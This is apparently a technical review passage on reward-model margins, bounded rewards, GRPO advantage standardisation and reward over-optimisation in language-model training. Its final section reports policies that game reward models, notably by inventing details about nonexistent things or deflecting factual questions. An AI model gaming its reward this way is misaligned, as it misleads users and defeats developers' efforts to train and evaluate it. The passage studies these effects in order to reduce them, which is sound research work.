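The reported 7% increase in win rate is relative. The absolute increase is 0.6 percentage points, which is less than its standard error of about 1 point on 805 prompts. The 40% reduction in length is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test prompts, but it comes from a single training run for each reward model.

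Centring alone cannot have caused either change. The team sampled two responses per prompt, and in that case RLOO uses only the difference between their scores, so any shared offset cancels. The policies must have diverged because the penalty altered which responses scored higher, or by how much. A plausible explanation is that the reward model relied less on style and so stopped rewarding padding.

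### Why stronger centring hurt BaseReward

Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result with the squared-sum penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for images and text on about 200,000 preference pairs and raised λ from 0 to 0.1. Performance fell on various measures as λ increased, and they left the penalty out of their final model.

The per-pair penalty centres the scores within every pair, whereas the batch penalty centres only the batch as a whole. Suppose that a reward model subtracts w points for each factual error and adds a constant b. One prompt has responses with 0 and 1 errors, and a harder prompt has responses with 4 and 5. Both margins equal w. If b = 2.5w, the four scores average zero, so the batch penalty is zero and does not limit w. The pair sums are 4w and −4w, so the per-pair penalty averages 16λw². This limits w, and therefore both margins, to 2.46 for λ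 = 0.001, 0.90 for λ = 0.01 and 0.15 for λ = 0.1.

When pairs share weights, the squared-sum penalty can shrink margins, but it does so by penalising the model for correctly scoring one prompt's answers higher than another's. A large network can partly avoid this by learning a separate offset for each kind of prompt, but it must then predict from the prompt how good the answers will be, which doesn't help it rank them.

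The two penalties also differ greatly in strength. The variance V of the pair averages has a weight of 4λ in the per-pair penalty and λ/B in the batch penalty. With the batches of 128 pairs that Hong and colleagues used, the same λ gives V 512 times as much weight in the per-pair penalty. The strongest setting in BaseReward therefore gave V about 5,000 times as much weight as the strongest setting in the RM-Bench experiment. Zhang and colleagues may have tested a useful kind of penalty at strengths that could only do harm.

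The choice of benchmark accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Hong and colleagues found no gain in overall accuracy either, and their improvement appears only when hard and easy comparisons are separated. The data also differ. BaseReward's ablation used preferences about images, where reward models may be less likely to use style as a shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues also tried length normalisation, which divides each score by log(length + 1), and saw no improvement. This may be because the division penalises longer responses only when scores are positive, and nothing in the ranking loss makes them positive. A raw score of 5 becomes 1.08 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.83 for one of 400 tokens, so the longer response ranks lower. A raw score of −5 becomes −1.08 and −0.83, so the longer response ranks higher.

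### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is the soft-target loss of Kim and colleagues with the same target, q = 1 − ε, for every pair. On a pair with one label, the best margin is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

| ε | Best Δ with one label | Best Δ with 75% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 1.07 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.62 |

An ε of 0.05 therefore keeps margins near 2.94. The limit is soft because the gradient that narrows an inflated margin never exceeds ε in magnitude. At Δ = 10, that magnitude is 0.05 with label smoothing, compared with 1.0 for the separate-squares penalty at λ = 0.1. Like the penalty in the 2026 Bayesian reward model, label smoothing gives every single-label pair the same optimal margin, whatever the responses contain.

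The argument for smoothing is that a single label overstates agreement. If 85% of people would typically choose the labelled response, an ε of 0.15 makes the target right on average, though it is too low for near-unanimous pairs and too high for close ones. The argument is weaker when a dataset has many labels per pair, because the labels already reflect disagreement and smoothing, like other soft targets, counts it again.

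There is little direct evidence on label smoothing in reward models, and most of it is unfavourable. In the NormBT experiments, label smoothing lowered average accuracy for both models. Accuracy may be the wrong test, since smoothing is meant to improve calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly but not perfectly with their benchmark accuracy. It leaves the effects of poor calibration on later training to future work.

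### Iterative data smoothing

The algorithm that Zhu and colleagues proposed after their three-option example lets the targets change during training. Each comparison i starts with its original label, y_i = 1 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. In every round, the model takes a training step on the current labels. The algorithm then moves each label towards the model's own prediction:

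$$y_i \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,y_i + \eta\,\sigma(\Delta_i),$$

where Δ_i is the score of the first response minus that of the second and η sets how fast labels change.

In their neural-network experiments, η was 0.7 and the labels changed once per epoch. Suppose the original label is 1. If the model predicts 0.7 after the first epoch, the new label is 0.79, which limits the margin in the second epoch to 1.32. If the model predicts 0.3, the new label is 0.51, so the pair has almost no influence. If it predicts 0.1, the new label is 0.37 and the preference has reversed. This reduces the influence of suspect labels, provided that the model has learned enough from other pairs to predict the opposite preference. By the end of the third epoch, the original label contributes less than 3% of the current one.

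Zhu and colleagues prove that the only resting point for a pair is a margin of 0 with a label of 0.5, which would mean that the algorithm erases every preference if it runs long enough. But their equations do not quite match the printed algorithm. The equations track one label for the pair and use one minus that label for comparisons that went the other way, whereas the printed algorithm moves the labels of all comparisons towards the same prediction. Under the printed algorithm, training stops wherever the labels equal the predictions, which can happen at any margin.

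A short calculation shows where it stops. Let p be the share of labels that favour the first response, ȳ the average current label and a the speed at which training changes this pair's margin. With small steps,

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = a\,(\bar y - \sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \frac{d\bar y}{dt} = \eta\,(\sigma(\Delta) - \bar y).$$

The two changes are always in the ratio −a to η, so Δ/a + ȳ/η stays constant. Starting from Δ = 0 and ȳ = p, the margin settles where

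$$\frac{\eta}{a}\,\Delta = p - \sigma(\Delta).$$

This is the same balance as for the separate-squares penalty with λ = η/a, so the first table in this section gives the margins for both methods. With a single label and a = 100η, the margin settles at 3.36.

Unlike λ, the speed a differs from pair to pair. Responses that labellers compare often have a high speed, so their scores settle near the observed agreement, while rarely compared ones stay near a margin of zero, as Zhu and colleagues intended. Pairs with similar hidden states also have a low speed, and a pair separated by a tenth of the distance can have a hundredth of the speed. Its margin settles at 0.40 when the margin of a pair at the full distance settles at 3.36. Iterative data smoothing can therefore keep the scores of similar responses close without measuring similarity, and it would do the same for the working and buggy Go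 programs.

The experiments favour the method, though the simulation with 10 and 20 options used only one random seed. In that simulation, the test loss kept falling until training converged, and the policy reached the best option. The test loss also fell steadily for the neural reward models, which had overfitted under the ordinary loss.

Zhu and colleagues took the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss from each method and used it to train a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the smoothed one. On the summarisation data, a small difference in loss and accuracy still led to a clear difference in the policy's true reward.

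Part of the stability may come from returning to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which the team found helpful because poor labels in one epoch could damage the model. This protects any training method against a rising loss, and the paper does not say whether the ordinary runs did the same. A variant that weights each pair by the model's confidence has the true rewards among its resting points, but it did worse in preliminary experiments and also overfitted.

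### Bounding the output itself

None of the methods above guarantees a limit on the scores of new responses, but a bounded output layer does. If z is the raw output and the score is

$$r = \frac{R}{2}\tanh(z),$$

every score lies between −R/2 and R/2, and no two responses can differ by more than R. The limit of R/β on the policy's divergence from its starting model then holds for all responses.

Even with the bound, the ranking loss pushes the raw output z outwards, where the function flattens. With R = 3, raw outputs of 2 and 4 become scores of 1.446 and 1.499, so good responses can get almost the same score. If most of the policy's responses are in that region, Razin and colleagues' theorem predicts that the low reward variance will slow its training.

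Regularising the hidden states is less direct. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues that keeps training the reward model to generate text while it learns to score. This discourages changes that would make the hidden states less useful for generating text, but it sets no limit on the margin.

BaseReward comes closest to testing a bounded layer. Zhang and colleagues varied the layers that turn the hidden state into a score, and one version put a tanh between two linear layers. This bounds the score by the sum of the absolute weights in the last layer, but with a few thousand units that sum is typically in the tens, far above any margin of interest.

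| Scoring layers | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench | Accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| Two linear layers, nothing between | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Two layers with tanh | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| Two layers with SiLU | 76.5% | 92.9% |

SiLU has no upper bound but did better than tanh on both benchmarks, so the improvement over linear layers probably did not come from bounding. The improvement itself is uncertain. Two linear layers with nothing between them can represent only what one can, yet the one-layer and two-layer versions differ in accuracy by 2.9 points on the second benchmark, which is also the gap between SiLU and the two linear layers.

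## What bounded margins change in policy training

A change in score margins affects the policy only if the reinforcement learning algorithm does not cancel it out. With some common algorithms, halving every margin has no effect because the algorithm rescales the scores. A bound on margins can still affect the policy if it changes their relative sizes, but whether it helps depends on which margins it compresses.

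### Rescaling within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their scores. It gives each response an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out the standard formula:

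$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon}.$$

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero.

Halving every score halves both r_i − r̄ and s, so the advantages stay the same apart from the tiny effect of ε. Compressing only the largest margins changes the advantages.

| Scores of four responses | Advantages |
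|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 9 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 4.5 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | −1.18, −0.51, 0.17, 1.52 |

When the top score drops from 9 to 4, the advantage of the response that scores 2 changes from negative to positive, so training makes that response more likely instead of less. This is an improvement if the top response was an odd one that the reward model had overrated. If it was the only correct answer, the policy learns to give a wrong answer more often.

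*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two responses, standardisation keeps only the sign of their score difference. The advantages are 1 and −1 whether the margin is 0.1 or 10, so capping the margin makes no difference unless it changes which response scores higher.

Standardisation also removes differences in score spread between prompts, which undermines similarity caps. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.09 give the same advantages as 0, 1, 2 and 9. A reward model with a similarity cap might correctly give four nearly identical responses close scores, but GRPO would stretch the gaps back to the usual size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a similar problem in training language-model agents. When every attempt in a group failed the task, standardisation stretched a deliberately small auxiliary reward into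 full-size advantages.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, describe a bonus that cancelled in the same way. They doubled a judge model's reward for correct verdicts if it was right whichever of two stories it read first. The bonus multiplied every correct reward in a group by the same factor, so it had practically no effect on training. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that such prompt-specific scaling survives if the algorithm subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A developer who wants similarity caps to influence the policy should probably leave out that division too.

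### The KL penalty and the scale of the scores

If the algorithm does not standardise scores, their overall scale matters mainly because of the KL penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, expected rescaling to make no difference to their reinforcement learning runs, because the Adam optimiser adjusts its steps to the size of the gradient. Most of those runs had no KL penalty. With a penalty, the gradient has a part g_r from the reward and a part g_KL from the penalty, and halving every score turns it into

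$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,g_r - \beta\, g_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(g_r - 2\beta\, g_{KL}\big).$$

Adam compensates for the factor of ½ outside the brackets but not for the doubled β inside them. *CorrGRPO* (2026) similarly points out that rescaling advantages without changing β preserves the direction of the reward part of the gradient but generally changes the direction of the full gradient.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the starting policy gives them equal probability, and β = 1. With raw scores, the best policy chooses the better response 98% of the time if the margin is 4 and 88% of the time if it is 2. Under GRPO with groups of two and a separate KL penalty, the policy settles at 73% in both cases, because the advantages are 1 and −1 whatever the margin.

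*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) compares raw and standardised rewards when each response earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the starting policy succeeds with probability p and β is large, the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best one is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) with raw rewards and 1/(2β²) with standardised ones. Halving the raw rewards would divide the raw-reward divergence by four and leave the standardised-reward divergence unchanged.

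Some implementations subtract the KL penalty from the reward and then standardise the result. Halving the scores then makes the penalty relatively stronger, as it does with raw scores. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that subtracting the penalty first also changes what the algorithm optimises. With right-or-wrong rewards, standardised training maximises a curved function of the success rate, so a penalty inside that function is not equivalent to one outside it.

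### Bounding the scores of new responses

Capping the margins between training pairs does not limit the scores of responses that the policy writes later. Suppose a reward model gives 1.25 points for each confident-sounding phrase. Two training responses that differ by two of these phrases have a margin of 2.5, the turning point for a cap of 5. A policy that adds 20 of them gains 25 points. A bounded output layer does limit the gain, as does a bounded function applied to the score during reinforcement learning.

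Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a function from the probability that a response is good, meaning that people would prefer it to a reference response. They want the trained policy to give each response its original probability multiplied by P(good)^(1/β). For the best KL-penalised policy that factor is exp(u/β), so the reward u must be the logarithm of P(good). Under the Bradley-Terry model this gives

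$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r_ref is the reference response's score. This is minus the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair in which the policy's response beats the reference. It has a ceiling of 0 but no floor.

In one example, two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. With β = 0.1, the factors would be about 11 billion and 1.09.

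The team trained PaLM 2 policies on Anthropic's preference data with PPO and varied the strength of the KL penalty. For helpfulness, r_ref was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. For harmlessness, it came from variations on "I can't answer that". The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every level of KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model, so the gain cannot come merely from staying closer to the starting model. Policies trained with it also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

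Neither part of the transformation helped alone. Subtracting r_ref does not change the best policy, and taking the log-sigmoid of an uncentred score flattens the reward at an arbitrary point.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the sigmoid σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, averaged over one or more reference responses from the starting model. They call the method Preference as Reward (PAR) because the reward is the predicted probability that the policy's response beats the reference.

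| Score minus reference score | Log-sigmoid reward | PAR reward |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.01 | 0.007 |
| −1 | −1.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0.993 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Both rewards are almost flat above 5, but improving a response from −5 to −4 adds 0.99 points under the log-sigmoid and only 0.01 under PAR. Training with the log-sigmoid therefore puts more weight on improving very poor responses.

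### How much bounded rewards helped

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO for one epoch under each of several reward treatments. The table shows each policy's length-corrected win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Treatment | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Squared penalty in reward-model training | 0.0% | 1,868 |
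| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score standardised by its running mean and spread | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The squared penalty, the treatment closest to margin regularisation, did not prevent the collapse. ODIN's quality score also ended at 0%, with the longest responses (3,672). Clipping probably failed because its range follows the running mean and so rises with the policy's scores.

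The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% exaggerates the benefit of PAR. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.005), and the comparison used the checkpoint after one epoch, by which time the raw-score policy had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main advantage is giving the developer more time to stop training before quality falls. A stronger KL penalty or a fixed ceiling on the raw score also reduced over-optimisation in their tests. The log-sigmoid did worse here than in the PaLM 2 experiments, where the team had tuned the KL penalty for each reward.

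The bound on the best policy's KL divergence is too loose to explain PAR's success. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the bound R/β is 200, while choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 10.

Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to the critic, a second model that PPO trains to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. Large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which makes policy updates erratic. Their theorem limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With their γ of 0.999, the limit is a million, which is too high to tell us much about these runs.

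The PAR experiments give better evidence for the critic explanation. On Anthropic's preference data, the small Gemma policy trained with A2C, which uses a critic, ended with a win rate of 40% under raw scores and about 74% under PAR. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under raw scores and ended near 62% under PAR. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the final win rate was slightly higher under raw scores (84%) than under PAR (81%). Since GRPO already removes the overall scale, PAR could affect these runs only by changing the relative sizes of the margins.

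The reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's win rates up to a prediction of about 0.8, then diverged. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a margin of 1.4, well below 2.5, the lowest turning point under PCRM's published constants. For a reward model like this one, which is about 70% accurate, PCRM's caps would still allow much of the unreliable range.

### Why small margins can slow learning

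Razin and colleagues make the strongest case against tight bounds on the margin. Their lower bound on training time holds because low reward variance makes the gradient of the expected reward small. The higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

A second theorem shows that an accurate reward model does not guarantee fast learning. It assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. For any such starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes a given improvement in true reward take arbitrarily long. Another reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly yet produces the improvement quickly, because it scores one good response much higher than all the others. These constructions are extreme, but they show that the speed of learning depends on where the large score gaps are.

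To test this, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO and used ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on sets of preference pairs, of which the policy had generated between 0% and 100%. They also made a compressed copy of the true reward, with the same ranking but smaller gaps between scores. All rewards were on a common scale. The accuracy below is for pairs of the policy's own responses.

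| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% policy-written pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model, 50% policy-written pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model, no policy-written pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first two epochs, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, one of which the team had designed to be slow.

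The advantage of high variance did not last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. In a separate test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not improve.

Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models for larger margins, citing the *Llama 2* loss as one way to do so. Their theorem gives a rough idea of how much a tight cap could slow training. If a cap makes every margin between the policy's responses five times smaller, the reward variance falls by a factor of 25 and the lower bound on training time rises by a factor of 2.9. But a developer can undo a uniform reduction exactly by multiplying the scores by five, and GRPO does so automatically. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that scaling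 up rewards did not change their results, and they suspect that it also amplified noise in the gradient. That is a reason not to scale up a reward that was already flat, but it does not apply to restoring scores that a cap has shrunk evenly.

A similarity cap is unlikely to shrink margins evenly. Responses that one policy writes to the same prompt are usually more alike than responses from different models or people. A cap tight enough to matter would therefore compress the margins between a policy's own responses, which determine reward variance, and rescaling could not restore their size relative to other margins. The policy would lose nothing if those margins were mostly noise, but it would learn the most useful distinction slowly if they separated working programs from buggy ones. PCRM's published constants are probably too loose to cause this problem, but the tightest setting that Zhou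 and colleagues tried, with a turning point of 0.5, could.

Two other papers also find that reward variance helps. *MMR1* (2025) proves that under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the guaranteed improvement on a prompt is proportional to its reward variance. *ReDit* (2025) reports faster convergence after adding random noise to rewards that take only a few values. The noise contains no information about quality, so it presumably helps by breaking ties.

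### Over-optimisation without large margins

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, and optimised policies against those. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

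$$R = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The true reward rises at first, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and then falls. Larger reward models and more preference data both led to better true rewards.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty did not raise the true reward at any given divergence but only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of reward against divergence. It also notes that this result may depend on the training settings. Since halving every margin is equivalent to doubling β, uniformly smaller margins should also only stop the policy earlier. To reach a better curve, a method has to change the order or relative spacing of the scores, as the log-sigmoid did in the PaLM 2 experiments.

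Gao and colleagues also found over-optimisation when they picked the highest-scoring of n responses without training the policy further. This choice depends only on the order of the scores, so ranking errors alone are enough to cause over-optimisation, and no cap or bounded function that preserves the order would change which response is picked.

Recent experiments confirm this in policy training. Raychev and colleagues used judges that reported only which of two stories was better, so the training signal contained no margins. When the policy was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, its rating from a larger reference judge peaked at 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by step 460. Judges that answered directly were less accurate on fixed test pairs, but policies trained with them reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

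Checklist scores, which cannot exceed 100%, show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training score kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared reward models of matched accuracy and found that 41% to 66% of the policy's gain in score did not reflect true quality. One reward model favoured confident, specific claims, and its policies learned to invent details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions. Another favoured displays of diligence, and its policies deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Neither reward model checked facts, so capping margins would have reduced the reward for correct details as well as invented ones.
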